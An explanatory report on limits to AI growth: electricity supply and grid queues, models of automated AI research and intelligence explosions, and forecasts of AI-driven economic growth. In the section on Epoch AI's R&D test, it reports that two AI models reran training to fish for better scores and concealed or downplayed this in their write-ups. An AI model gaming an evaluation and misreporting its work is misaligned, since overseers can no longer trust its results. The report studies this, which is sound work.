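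If electricity makes up 17% of the cost of computing, doubling its price raises the total cost by 17%. With a demand elasticity of −1, customers would then buy about 15% less computing. At the latest growth rate, the world adds that much computing in two months. The price of electricity would have to rise almost fivefold before it made up half the total cost.

Electricity's small share of the cost of computing also makes the rebound smaller. If chips needed half the electricity but cost the same to buy, the total cost of computing would fall by only 9%. Even at ε = 1.5, electricity use would then drop by about 43%. The formula above gives a 41% rise because it assumes that the price of computing halves. Any large rebound in AI therefore has to come from cheaper hardware and software, or from better models. The exception is a site that can't get more power, where the owner will use any electricity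 saved to run more chips.

### Generation, connection and delay

In *What you need to know about AI energy use*, an overview for Epoch AI, Ostrovsky (2026) expects power supply to keep up because companies that can pay for the chips can probably pay for the electricity. Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI argued in December 2025 that power was less of a bottleneck than people thought.

Grid operators are much more pessimistic. The Texas operator, ERCOT, expects to run short of power in summer 2028. In 2025 PJM, which serves an area from Chicago to New Jersey, failed to buy enough future capacity to meet the demand it projected. In May 2026 the body overseeing the North American grid's reliability issued its rarest level of alert over data centres, as Maksimov (2026) notes in *Information Is Power*.

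These warnings describe a gap that will open if data centres connect on schedule and supply doesn't respond. But supply does respond when developers can build. Between 2020 and late 2025, peak solar output in Texas rose from 4 GW to almost 30 GW, and battery storage rose from hardly any to 8.6 GW. A modern gas plant costs about $2,500 per kilowatt, so building one to power a site like Stargate would add only 7% or 8% to the site's cost.

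The longer wait is for a connection to the grid. Works in Progress reports that the median power plant waited less than 20 months to connect in 2005 and 55 months in 2023. Grid operators study requests in the order they arrive and charge very little, so developers submit projects they may never build, sometimes the same project in several places. Developers have withdrawn 72% of requests since 2000, and when a project drops out, the operator may have to redo the studies of projects behind it in the queue. Longer waits encourage more speculative requests, which lengthen the waits again, and the charge is too low to curb this amplifying feedback. Works in Progress proposes auctioning places in a faster queue.

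Buyers can't get the equipment quickly either, even if they have the money. According to *Power Is the First AI Policy*, from New York University's research institute DRI, the wait for an electrical transformer has grown from 24–30 months to four or five years.

Some developers arrange their own on-site power. When xAI's data centre in Memphis opened in 2024, it could reportedly draw only 8 megawatts from the grid, so the company installed 422 megawatts of gas turbines. Microsoft signed deals for over 5 gigawatts of on-site power in part of 2026, according to SemiAnalysis (2026). On-site power usually costs more than grid power and is less reliable, but a developer who has already bought the chips loses far more by leaving them idle.

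Developers can also agree to use less power when demand peaks. Grids have to be large enough for a few hours of peak demand a year, and much of their capacity is idle the rest of the time. The Council on Foreign Relations article *America May Not Need a Massive Energy Build-Out* describes a Duke University study of this spare capacity. According to Works in Progress, the grid could take 76 GW of new demand if the new users disconnected for about 22 hours a year. US AI data centres would need about 100 GW in 2030 on current trends. No single disconnection would last more than a few hours, so batteries at $1,300 per kilowatt could cover it, for about 4% of the cost of a site like Stargate. Ostrovsky is more cautious and says that data centres would already be doing this if it were easy.

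Developers also need permission, which is harder to get by spending more. Ostrovsky reports that nitrogen dioxide, which can aggravate respiratory diseases, spiked in nearby neighbourhoods after xAI installed its turbines. New York has considered pausing construction of large data centres for a year. Such limits can tighten as the industry grows, because each new site gives more voters a reason to object.

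Delays in adding capacity can reduce a company's compute more than higher power prices do. Suppose a company plans to expand its compute from 100 units to 260 in a year, but half the new capacity is late. It ends the year with 180 units, 31% less than planned. That loss is about twice the loss from a doubled power price. NYU DRI reports that nearly half of the 12 GW of US data-centre capacity planned for 2026 faced delay or cancellation.

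Epoch AI finds that the record power capacity of a single AI data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Limited power has made AI's growth slower and more expensive than developers wanted, especially at particular sites, but hasn't stopped it. Power would cap that growth nationally only if the workarounds all failed at the same time.

### Inflated requests

Forecasts of a shortage depend on how much of the projected demand will materialize. Levy (2025) reported for the Associated Press that regulators and lawmakers were questioning utilities that said they would need two or three times more electricity within a few years. *Planners Have Tools to Manage Large Load Forecast Uncertainty. Are They Working?*, from RMI, the institute where Lovins worked in 1999, reports that utilities nationwide expect peak demand to grow by 166 GW by 2030, or 15 times New York City's peak. Georgia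 Power alone has potential projects that would need more than 68 GW, about four times the most it has ever supplied, but the developers behind more than 60 GW of that have made no binding commitment.

ERCOT found that large users due to connect between 2022 and 2024 were about 220 days late on average, and that data centres drew only about half the power they had requested. It now allows for both, and its 2030 forecast includes 37% of the requested demand. The correction is sensible but could go out of date, since it is based on a few years when the industry was much smaller. Some late projects may also have been waiting for power, in which case the missing demand is a result of shortage.

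In a 2026 guide for regulators, Koomey and the energy group GridLab warn about inflated and duplicate requests and advise planners to examine the assumptions behind any forecast of explosive growth. They also say that people have overestimated computing's energy use for decades. People did overestimate it in 1999, but the 2016 report that Koomey co-wrote underestimated it. Koomey and GridLab stress that both the demand for computing and its future efficiency are uncertain.

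Electricity demand forecasts can do harm whether they are too high or too low. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article *Why data center growth forecasts are essential to mitigating their impact* describes an overestimate in the Pacific Northwest, where demand had grown 7% a year for two decades. Forecasters assumed this growth would continue, and a public power company in Washington State began building five nuclear plants. The energy shocks of the 1970s ended the trend. The company finished one plant and in 1983 announced that it could not repay $2.25 billion of bonds. Some households in the region still pay for reactors that never produced power. A forecast that is too low can cause blackouts. In August 2020, nearly half a million people in California lost power when a heat wave pushed demand above what planners had allowed for.

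A forecast of demand can raise bills before the demand exists. PJM pays power plants in advance to be available, and the cost of its 2025 auction rose to $14.7 billion from $2.2 billion the year before. Wholesale prices in its region were 76% higher in early 2026 than a year earlier, and an independent monitor attributed up to a quarter of the increase to data centres. Some observers blame PJM's forecasts more than actual use, because prices rose much less in Texas, which relies less on forecasts to set them. But growing demand can lower bills when a grid has spare capacity, because more customers share its fixed costs. Ostrovsky cites a Berkeley Lab study that found this pattern across US states.

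Some utilities now make developers bear more of the risk. In 2025 AEP Ohio introduced non-refundable study fees and exit fees for data centres. Requests fell from 30 GW to 13 GW, and developers signed new contracts for 5.6 GW. The Bulletin also recommends "take-or-pay" terms, under which a developer pays for power it promised to use but didn't. These terms protect other customers if the demand never arrives. They also improve the forecast, because a developer who must pay for unused power has good reason to request only what it needs.

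## Automated AI research when computing power is limited

Chips and electricity limit how fast AI can grow, but developers might get more from the chips they have by letting AI improve its own software. The AI develops better algorithms, which allow the same chips to do more research. If this loop keeps accelerating, the result is called an intelligence explosion, or a software-only intelligence explosion if it needs no extra chips.

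A forecaster who assumes a fixed pace of research leaves out this amplifying response. But someone who includes it can make a similar mistake by assuming that the number of AI researchers multiplies and ignoring the other inputs that research needs.

### When the loop speeds up

Let A be the quality of algorithms, measured by how much useful work a given chip can do. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use a standard equation for research progress, which amounts to:

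**growth rate of A = θ × A^(φ − 1) × (research effort)^λ**

The constant θ sets the overall pace. If φ is below 1, each further percentage improvement is harder to find than the one before. λ is at most 1 because researchers working side by side may duplicate each other's work, so twice as many of them may make less than twice the progress.

If AI running on a fixed number of chips does all the research, and research needs only labour, then doubling A doubles the research effort, and the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(φ + λ − 1). Progress speeds up if φ + λ is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1.

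Researchers often write this condition as r > 1, where r = λ/(1 − φ). Here r is the number of times algorithm quality doubles when research effort doubles once. The table assumes that λ is 1 and that the first doubling of A takes a year.

| r | Each doubling of A takes | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 35% longer than the last | 53 years |
| 1 | as long as the last | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 11% less time than the last | 6.3 years |
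| 1.9 | 28% less time than the last | 3.4 years |

Ten doublings make the algorithms about 1,000 times better. If r stays above 1, the equation gives infinite quality at a finite date, so some limit outside the equation must slow progress before then.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research, but warns that the data are limited and the models stylised. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* is a little more cautious, saying that r could be below 1 but has a good chance of being above it. Estimates based on past progress may be too high for a future in which the number of chips is fixed, because labs' compute was growing quickly during the years that supply the evidence. If the extra chips caused some of the progress, r for labour alone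 would be lower.

### Ninety per cent instant, ten times faster

Automated AI research uses compute to run the AI researchers, to run their experiments, and to train the next model. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats each of these uses as a possible bottleneck. When the number of chips is fixed, a lab that runs more AI researchers has less compute left for their experiments.

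Suppose a ten-week research project consists of nine weeks of reading, programming and analysis and one week of waiting for an experiment to run. If AI makes the first nine weeks' work instantaneous, the project takes one week. Research is then ten times faster, and no further improvement in those tasks can speed it up more. In general, if work that took a share s of the project's time becomes instantaneous, the project speeds up by a factor of 1/(1 − s).

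Even the tenfold gain requires spare chips. A team with its own chips and only one project leaves the chips idle nine weeks out of ten, so it can run experiments ten times as often. But a large lab shares its chips among many projects and keeps them busy. Without more chips, it can't run more experiments of the same size, so it gains only if AI chooses better experiments or makes them smaller.

How much that helps depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute. Economists often combine two inputs with this formula, written here with equal weights:

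**research effort = [½ × labour^((σ − 1)/σ) + ½ × compute^((σ − 1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ − 1))**

When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes the square root of the product of labour and compute. The next table starts with one unit of each and keeps compute fixed while labour grows.

| σ | Research effort with 100 times the labour | With 10,000 times the labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
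| 0.83 | 6.0 | 15 | 32 |
| 1 | 10 | 100 | none |
| 2 | 30 | 2,550 | none |

The 0.83 comes from an example in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* by Tom Davidson, a researcher at the Oxford institute Forethought. Labour and compute are complements at that value, so there is a ceiling, but it is 32 times the starting level. If progress is proportional to effort, a lab near that ceiling could at first make decades of progress in a year. At a σ of 0.5, the ceiling is only twice the starting level. So "compute is a bottleneck" could be true whether software progress becomes dramatically faster or barely changes.

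### Two opposite estimates

Whitfill and Wu work out how σ affects the loop in the long run. If σ is above 1, labour can replace compute, and the earlier condition, φ + λ > 1, still applies. If σ is exactly 1, labour counts only in proportion to its weight in the formula, so the condition is harder to meet. If σ is below 1, research effort stops growing, and progress can keep accelerating only if φ is above 1. But if φ were above 1, a constant number of human researchers would be enough to cause an explosion, which they find fairly implausible.

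The estimate of σ uses 27 company-years of data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over this period, the price of a calculation fell sharply relative to researchers' wages. If companies respond to such a change by using much more compute per researcher, compute and researchers are substitutes. The estimate was 2.58, which means that when the relative price of compute halves, a company uses about six times as much compute per researcher.

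But researchers may need a certain number of experiments close to the size of the largest models, and those models have grown enormously. Whitfill and Wu therefore estimated σ again, counting such experiments instead of calculations, and got −0.10. σ can't be negative in theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra labour would be useless without more experiments.

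The two versions disagree because a calculation became cheaper while a frontier experiment became more expensive, even relative to wages. In both, companies spent a growing share of their research money on compute. That growth means they were substituting towards compute if its price was falling, but if its price was rising, they evidently could not easily replace it.

The data are not enough to determine which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had one report of how OpenAI divided its compute in 2024, and they assumed from it that every company in every year used a third as much compute for research as for training. That assumption determines the number of frontier experiments, and they acknowledge that it could make the second estimate badly wrong.

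The first estimate is not very secure either. It falls to 1.49 when the data start in 2020, and to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculate the price of compute differently. They describe these results as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below the critical threshold of 1. Whitfill later agreed that σ might also change over time, in which case an explosion could start and then die out as σ fell below 1.

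### Redesigning the experiments

In his 2025 research note for Forethought, Davidson replies to the compute objection that researchers would redesign their experiments. People who make the objection assume that a huge AI workforce would queue to run the experiments that people run today. With so much labour and so few chips, the workforce would have strong reason to plan experiments more carefully and run smaller ones. Whitfill and Wu mention the same possibilities as reasons σ could be high.

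The argument omits this real response, and σ is probably larger after labs have had time to reorganise, just as the supply of electricians is larger once apprentices have qualified. But the response may have limits. If an experiment at a thousandth of full size is just as informative, a lab can run a thousand times as many, but Whitfill and Wu point out that a fixed gain like this doesn't change the conditions for an explosion. For small experiments to remove the computing limit, AI would have to keep getting better at using them to predict the results of large ones. Some algorithms also work well in small models but fail in large ones, and a lab may find that out only by training a large model.

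More researchers may also get in one another's way, whether or not there are enough chips. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* models a limit on how much research can usefully happen at once, which technology can raise. If the limit rises as fast as research effort, the usual condition for an explosion still holds. If it rises more slowly, the explosion may take longer, or automation may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely.

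### When the chips can grow too

Holding the stock of chips fixed is itself a partial-equilibrium assumption. It is reasonable for a feedback loop that runs for a few months, but over several years the income from better AI pays for more chips.

*Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reviews what economic models imply about automating research. In many standard models, ideas get harder to find, so long-run growth depends on having more and more human researchers, and population growth limits their number. If machines can do research, the economy can use the output gained from earlier research to buy more research. Growth can then accelerate, although research tasks that still need people may hold it back.

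*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) uses one model for software and the rest of the economy. The model includes a network of research sectors, in which a discovery or an automated task in one sector makes research in the others more productive. For example, better software can help engineers design chips, and better chips can run more software research. This technological loop works alongside an economic one, in which higher output finances further research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

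So an explosion doesn't require r > 1 in software alone. In the terms of the feedback formula, a software loop with a strength of 0.8 fades by itself, but a further 0.3 from chips and investment takes the total to 1.1. (The numbers are only an illustration, and the real model has more moving parts.)

In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues assume that AI automates all software research and 5% of tasks in other sectors. Growth reaches a singularity, the point at which the equations give infinite output, within six years. Bottlenecks don't prevent this if automation of the remaining tasks advances fast enough. The result depends on full automation of software research, and six years is barely longer than the four or five needed to build an advanced chip factory.

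### Can AI do the research?

All these models depend on how much of a researcher's job AI can do. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two effects of better algorithms. Greater efficiency gives a lab more AI research labour per chip, and greater capability reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. When research tasks are complements, a lab gains little from running a million more copies of an AI that can't choose good research questions.

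In October 2026 Epoch AI published a test of whether AI could invent a training method as good as a recent human one (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, each got 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access. Neither had seen the human method, which trains a model on its own earlier mistakes. Sol's best attempt achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but it made training much slower. Epoch AI lowered the figure to 15% after correcting for the slowdown and excluding gains from rerunning near-identical training. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

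Both models had repeated training runs to get a better score by chance, and Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Their write-ups concealed or played down the repeats, so people had to check everything, which uses up some of the labour that automation is supposed to save. The human method was probably in the newer models' training data, but they still didn't match it. GPT-6 Astra did best, by rebuilding part of the method.

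In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) set a broader task. For each of two unpublished papers, they gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the paper's central question, six days, $3,000 of model use and separate chips for experiments. The papers' own authors then graded the results as if reviewing them for a leading conference. One result scored 2 out of 6 and the other 1, both clear rejections.

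The agents did all the engineering without help, including repairing faulty chip set-ups and running hundreds of experiments. Of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand, 9 had expected the agents to get stuck in errors. The agents' first ideas resembled those of the human authors. But the agents dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours, based on small tests, and responded to criticism by adding caveats instead of starting again.

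Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. Poor judgement limited them more than computing power did, so extra chips would probably have helped little. An agent using GPT-5.6 Sol repeated one of the tasks and showed most of the same faults, but it spent its whole budget in just over two days.

These tests measure whether an AI can carry a project from question to publishable result by itself. They cover three research questions. Each test compares the AI with human work that had already succeeded, which is a hard standard because many human projects fail. The graders in the Kirgis study knew that an AI had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues add that Anthropic deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research, so its failure in Epoch AI's test may understate what Anthropic's own staff can get from its models.

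Neither test estimates σ, which would require giving the same researchers different amounts of compute. The tests also don't measure how much faster a human team works when AI does its engineering. AI does better at improving a score on a fixed measure. In an experiment by Prime Intellect, an AI developer, agents tried to train a small language model in fewer steps. Fable 5 and Opus 5 did much better than the other models, but no model found a fundamentally new method.

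### Acceleration inside one lab

AI can speed up a lab's research long before it can do that research alone, if staff supply the judgement. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises an 11-week study of Anthropic by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and METR tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI. Estimates of the speed-up range from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and the estimate falls to 1.4 times when other labs' models are included.

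Karthik Tadepalli objected that the 80% leaves out how a lab responds to faster researchers. Faster researchers have more ideas to test, so the lab has a strong incentive to give them more compute. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) models progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Doubling both doubles progress, but doubling labour alone raises it only 1.46-fold. After allowing for the extra compute, Tadepalli puts AI's share of the acceleration below half.

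If Anthropic added that compute because AI had made its researchers more productive, it belongs in AI's share when we measure AI's total effect. But it has to be left out of a forecast of what AI could do with a fixed number of chips.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders can't check this properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the assessment relied on. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the redacted material includes the analysis of bottlenecks. New bottlenecks can also be hard to see in advance. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a companion essay to the Kirgis study, gives the example of energy for data centres, whose importance few people recognised until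 companies began investing on a huge scale.

Cotra (2026) calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a naive extrapolation of METR's result leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Any part of the acceleration that came from extra research compute will compound only while Anthropic can keep adding compute. It can move chips from other work to research, but once research has them all, it has to buy or rent more.

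## From automated tasks to economic growth

Faster research gives AI developers better models, but the wider economy grows only when firms use those models to produce more. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) lists estimates of what AI will add to annual growth, ranging from 0.07 to 30 percentage points. The lowest forecasts tend to assume that AI's abilities stay fixed, while the highest tend to assume that people will keep spending on whatever AI makes cheap.

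### Share times saving

Many of the low forecasts rest on Hulten's theorem, named after the economist Charles Hulten. It concerns total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per unit of labour and capital combined. For a small improvement:

**gain in TFP = share of costs affected × average cost saving**

If a hospital spends 5% of its budget on paperwork and software makes paperwork 20% cheaper, the hospital can treat the same patients for 1% less. The theorem applies the same calculation to a whole economy.

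Like partial-equilibrium reasoning, the theorem leaves out how firms and customers respond to the lower cost. This omission is safe when the change is small, but not when it is large. In a competitive market, firms have already arranged their spending so that the last dollar is worth about as much in one use as in another, so moving a few dollars around after a small change gains almost nothing.

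Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, applied the theorem to the next ten years of AI:

| Step | Figure |
|---|---|
| Tasks in the US economy that AI could affect | 20% |
| Share of those that firms can profitably automate within ten years | 23% |
| Tasks affected (20% × 23%) | 4.6% |
| Saving on labour in each task | 27% |
| Saving on the total cost of each task | 14.4% |
| Gain in TFP over ten years (4.6% × 14.4%) | 0.66% |

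The 27% comes from studies of people who used AI for writing or customer service, as Acemoglu (2024) explained in a commentary. The saving on total cost is smaller because labour is only part of the cost. Over ten years, the TFP gain is about 0.06% a year (one version of the paper gives a total of 0.71%). *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) reports that TFP in US private business has grown by 1.2% a year since 1950. AI would therefore add about a twentieth to that rate. Gross domestic product (GDP) would grow a little more than TFP because firms would also invest in AI.

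Acemoglu expects so little partly because the early studies covered tasks that are easy to learn. In harder tasks the right decision depends on context, and allowing for this lowers the estimate to 0.53%. Doctors could use AI for diagnosis, for example, but only if it became much more reliable. Acemoglu also warns that some of the new tasks AI makes possible may have negative social value, so a forecaster can't count them all as benefits.

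### What the low estimate keeps fixed

The numbers in the table are based on the assumption that AI stops improving, which Hulten's theorem doesn't require. The 20% comes from a 2023 study of what AI could help with. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), an essay by the Stanford economist Charles Jones, starts from the premise that AI is improving rapidly. In June 2024, AI had a 50% success rate on software projects that take a person about 11 minutes. By mid-2026, Jones reports, it had the same success rate on projects that take 12 hours. Most of the economy isn't software, so this doesn't translate directly into a new share of tasks, but 20% is unlikely to stay accurate for ten years.

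The 23% should rise too as AI gets cheaper. If firms could profitably automate every task in the 20%, the same calculation would give a gain of 2.9%. Better AI would also save more on each task.

*Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that Acemoglu's paper describes four channels through which AI could raise productivity. His estimate includes only two of them, automation and the help that AI gives with tasks people still do. It entirely omits useful new tasks and the discoveries that AI might speed up.

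Jones and Tonetti calculated how much US total factor productivity would have grown if machines had improved as they did but had performed only the tasks they already performed in 1950. Growth between 1950 and 2023 would have been about 87% lower. The exact figure is uncertain because Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT to estimate which tasks machines took over and when. Still, a forecaster in 1950 who correctly predicted how much every existing machine would improve, but assumed that machines would take over no new tasks, would have missed most of the growth.

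The theorem can give widely different answers depending on its inputs. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same method with their own reading of the evidence and got a median of 0.68 percentage points a year, roughly ten times Acemoglu's figure. Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek supposed that AI would make cognitive workers 30% more productive and that cognitive work is 60% of the economy. Multiplying the two gives an overall gain of 18%. This calculation assumes that every cognitive worker gets the full productivity gain and that the extra output is as valuable as existing output.

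### One task becomes ten times cheaper

To see what changes when the saving is large, suppose an economy has two tasks, office work and care work, which each take half of all spending. AI then makes office work ten times cheaper. Workers and equipment can move freely between the two tasks.

The result depends on σ, here the elasticity of substitution between the tasks. If *p* is the new cost of office work as a fraction of the old cost, output changes by this multiple:

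**output multiple = [½ × p^(1 − σ) + ½]^(−1/(1 − σ))**

When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes 1/√p. With *p* at 0.1, it gives:

| σ | Rise in output | Office work's new share of spending | Rise in output if office work were free |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8 times | 9% | 2 times |
| 0.3 | 2.1 times | 17% | 2.7 times |
| 0.5 | 2.3 times | 24% | 4 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 50% | no limit |
| 2 | 5.5 times | 91% | no limit |

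A forecaster who assumes that people will keep spending half their money on office work is assuming that σ is 1, and predicts that output will rise 3.2 times. If σ is really 0.5, output rises 2.3 times. Even free office work would only raise it fourfold. Former office workers would move into care and double the amount of care, and having unlimited office work to go with it would double the value of the result again. (At the same σ, the ceiling for AI research was only 2, because a lab with a fixed number of chips can't turn spare researchers into more chips.)

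Multiplying share by saving gives too low an answer here. Half of spending times a 90% saving is 45%, so the old output costs 55% as much as before, and output rises to 1.8 times its old level. This is the σ = 0 row, which assumes that people use no more office work per unit of care when its price falls. The choice of σ hardly matters for changes as small as Acemoglu's. With 4.6% of tasks and a 14.4% saving, every σ from 0 to 1 gives a gain between 0.67% and 0.72%. Acemoglu's method is therefore suitable for his inputs but wouldn't be for a forecast of transformative AI.

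### Baumol's cost disease and weak links

A haircut takes about as long as it did fifty years ago, but hairdressers still have to earn roughly what other jobs pay. As factories become more productive and wages rise, haircuts become more expensive compared with televisions. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. Spending shifts towards work whose productivity improves slowly, so rapid progress elsewhere adds less and less to total output.

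In the example with σ at 0.5, the first tenfold fall in the cost of office work raises output by 131% and leaves care work with 76% of spending. Because office work is then a smaller share of spending, a second tenfold fall would raise output by only 43%, and a third by 14%. An OECD forecast in Cunningham's list reduces its estimate of AI's effect for this reason.

Jones describes the same problem in terms of weak links, because a chain is only as strong as its weakest link. Today's desktop computers have 100 million times as many transistors as those of the 1970s, but nobody is 100 million times as productive. An economist's computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but the economist still has to decide which matrix to invert.

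Jones and Tonetti calculate how much output would rise if some of today's work became infinitely productive. Software is about 2% of US GDP, so infinitely productive software would add about 2% to output if σ is 0.5, and less if σ is lower. They put cognitive work at a third of GDP. If AI did all of it with infinite productivity, output would rise by only 18% with σ at 0.3.

These exercises also leave out the movement of freed resources into other tasks. Jones and Tonetti hold the output of all other tasks fixed, so people whose cognitive work is automated add nothing elsewhere. If all the freed resources moved into the remaining tasks and were fully productive there, the gain would be nearly 80%. That is too optimistic for the short run, since an accountant can't quickly become an electrician. The true figure lies between these two estimates and depends on how easily people can change jobs.

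The case for a σ below 1 rests partly on computers, whose share of US business income rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the dot-com boom but has since fallen to 3.0%, even though computing power has grown enormously. We would expect this if σ is low and the price of computing has collapsed. Jones and Tonetti chose 0.3 mainly because many studies find that labour and capital replace each other poorly, with most estimates between 0.3 and 0.7. In the Jones–Tonetti model, those estimates are an upper limit for σ between tasks, because they also reflect tasks that switch from workers to machines.

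All this evidence comes from machines that could do only some of the work. If AI starts doing many new tasks, spending on computing could rise even with a low σ, so today's growing AI budgets don't refute the weak-links account.

### Workers that a factory can make

The argument for explosive growth starts from the scarcity of workers. In an ordinary growth model, investment has diminishing returns because the workforce grows slowly. For example, a haulage firm with nine drivers gains little from a tenth lorry. If AI could do every job, the firm could buy an AI driver along with the lorry. Investment could then increase labour as well as capital, and doubling investment in both could double output.

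With nothing left to run short, growth follows a simple formula:

**growth rate = share of output invested × yearly output per dollar of capital − share of capital that wears out each year**

Jones and Tonetti use typical values for today's economy, which invests 20% of its output, produces 40 cents of output a year for each dollar of capital, and loses 5% of its capital to wear each year. If machines replaced every worker, these values would give growth of 0.20 × 0.40 − 0.05, or 3% a year. So replacing every worker doesn't by itself produce explosive growth, because growth also depends on how much the machines cost.

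| Output per dollar of capital | Growth if 5% wears out each year | Growth if 20% wears out each year |
|---|---|---|
| $0.40 | 3% | −12% |
| $1 | 15% | 0% |
| $2 | 35% | 20% |

The last column matters because AI chips lose their value much faster than buildings do. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI* argues that AI workers could be cheap enough for the effective workforce to grow at double-digit rates, if computation costs what it does today and an AI worker needs about as much of it as a human brain. It adds that how much computation they will need is very uncertain.

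Investment could change too. If each dollar of capital produces $1 of output a year and 20% of capital wears out annually, the economy doesn't grow when people invest 20% of output, but it grows 20% a year if high returns persuade them to invest 40%. A model by Jesús Fernández-Villaverde of the University of Pennsylvania gives annual growth of 11.7% or 2.2%, depending on how saving responds, according to EconoTimes' *Economist's Automation Model Puts Annual Growth at 11.7% or 2.2%* (2026).

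Better technology, including any that came from automated research, would raise output per dollar of capital, so growth would speed up from year to year.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, review a dozen arguments for and against AI automation causing explosive growth, which they define as growth about ten times faster than is typical of today's richest economies. They think widespread automation followed by explosive growth is about as likely as not by the end of the century. They find that many objections rest on a limit, such as land or the laws of physics, without an estimate of how much growth that limit would still allow. But they warn against high confidence in their own odds, because the argument for explosive growth uses growth models far outside the conditions in which economists have tested them.

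In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection*, a debate with the economist Matt Clancy, Tamay Besiroglu argued that AI could make economic growth much faster. Growth has accelerated before, after the invention of farming and again with the industrial revolution, and several poorer countries have grown by more than 10% a year while catching up with richer ones. Those countries show that an economy can build and reorganise at that speed, but they could copy existing technology, while the richest economies would also have to invent what they build.

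### Five conditions for double-digit growth

Some people in the industry expect explosive economic growth soon. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has mentioned 10% to 15% a year, and the investor Leopold Aschenbrenner 30% or more. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), the economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas reply that rates above 10% are extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They regard 4–5% as a more reasonable baseline, even though they believe an explosion in AI's abilities is already under way.

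One suggestion is to start with how much richer people will be, then work out the growth rate that implies. An economy that doubles in 15 years grows by 4.7% a year. Growth of 16.6% a year makes it ten times larger in 15 years and a hundred times larger in 30. Since growth starts from about 2% and can't jump immediately, it would have to exceed 16.6% in later years to reach the same level.

Moll and Imas accept that a textbook growth model can produce double-digit growth, but they argue that it does so only if five assumptions all hold.

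**Automation is fast and reaches the whole economy.** Jones notes that electric motors raised productivity only decades after their invention, because firms first had to reorganise factories built around steam power. Computers became vastly cheaper without raising long-run US growth above its usual 2%. AI might spread faster, because a sufficiently capable AI could perhaps do the reorganising itself.

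**Automation keeps adding a lot to growth only if people keep spending heavily on what AI automates.** This is Baumol's point. If office work grows by 30% a year but accounts for only 24% of spending, it adds about 7 percentage points to overall growth, and less each year as its share falls. Moll and Imas say spending could shift to messy jobs, goods that people value for the human contact, and scarce physical inputs. *The task is not the job*, by the economist Luis Garicano in Silicon Continent, explains the first two. Even if AI can do most of a job's tasks, it may not be able to do the whole job. And when machines can make most things, customers may pay extra for something because a person made it.

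**Customers buy the output and firms invest to produce it.** This may not hold if workers lose their incomes. In *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (Bennett School of Public Policy, 2026), Diane Coyle complains more broadly that economic studies of AI rarely address what people would want the extra productivity for.

**AI doesn't cause cyberattacks that destroy a lot of value.** Weak links make such damage worse. In the two-task economy with σ at 0.5, making office work ten times cheaper multiplies output by 2.3, but making it ten times more expensive cuts output by 77%. Jones also worries that weak links could slow the benefits of AI while bringing the risks sooner.

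**Technology itself advances explosively because AI automates research.** This is the least secure item on the list. If AI workers are cheap enough, the growth formula gives double-digit rates even without better technology. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* cites an official US estimate that research funded by private firms has added only about 0.2% a year to productivity. It predicts that most of AI's effect on growth will come from AI doing ordinary work.

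Any outcome can look improbable if it is broken into enough conditions that must all hold. If five independent conditions each have a 70% chance of holding, the chance that all five hold is only 17%. But these five aren't independent. AI good enough to automate research could probably also automate many other jobs, and rapid growth would give firms a strong reason to invest. The argument depends most on the second assumption, because it could fail even if AI became as capable as its developers expect.

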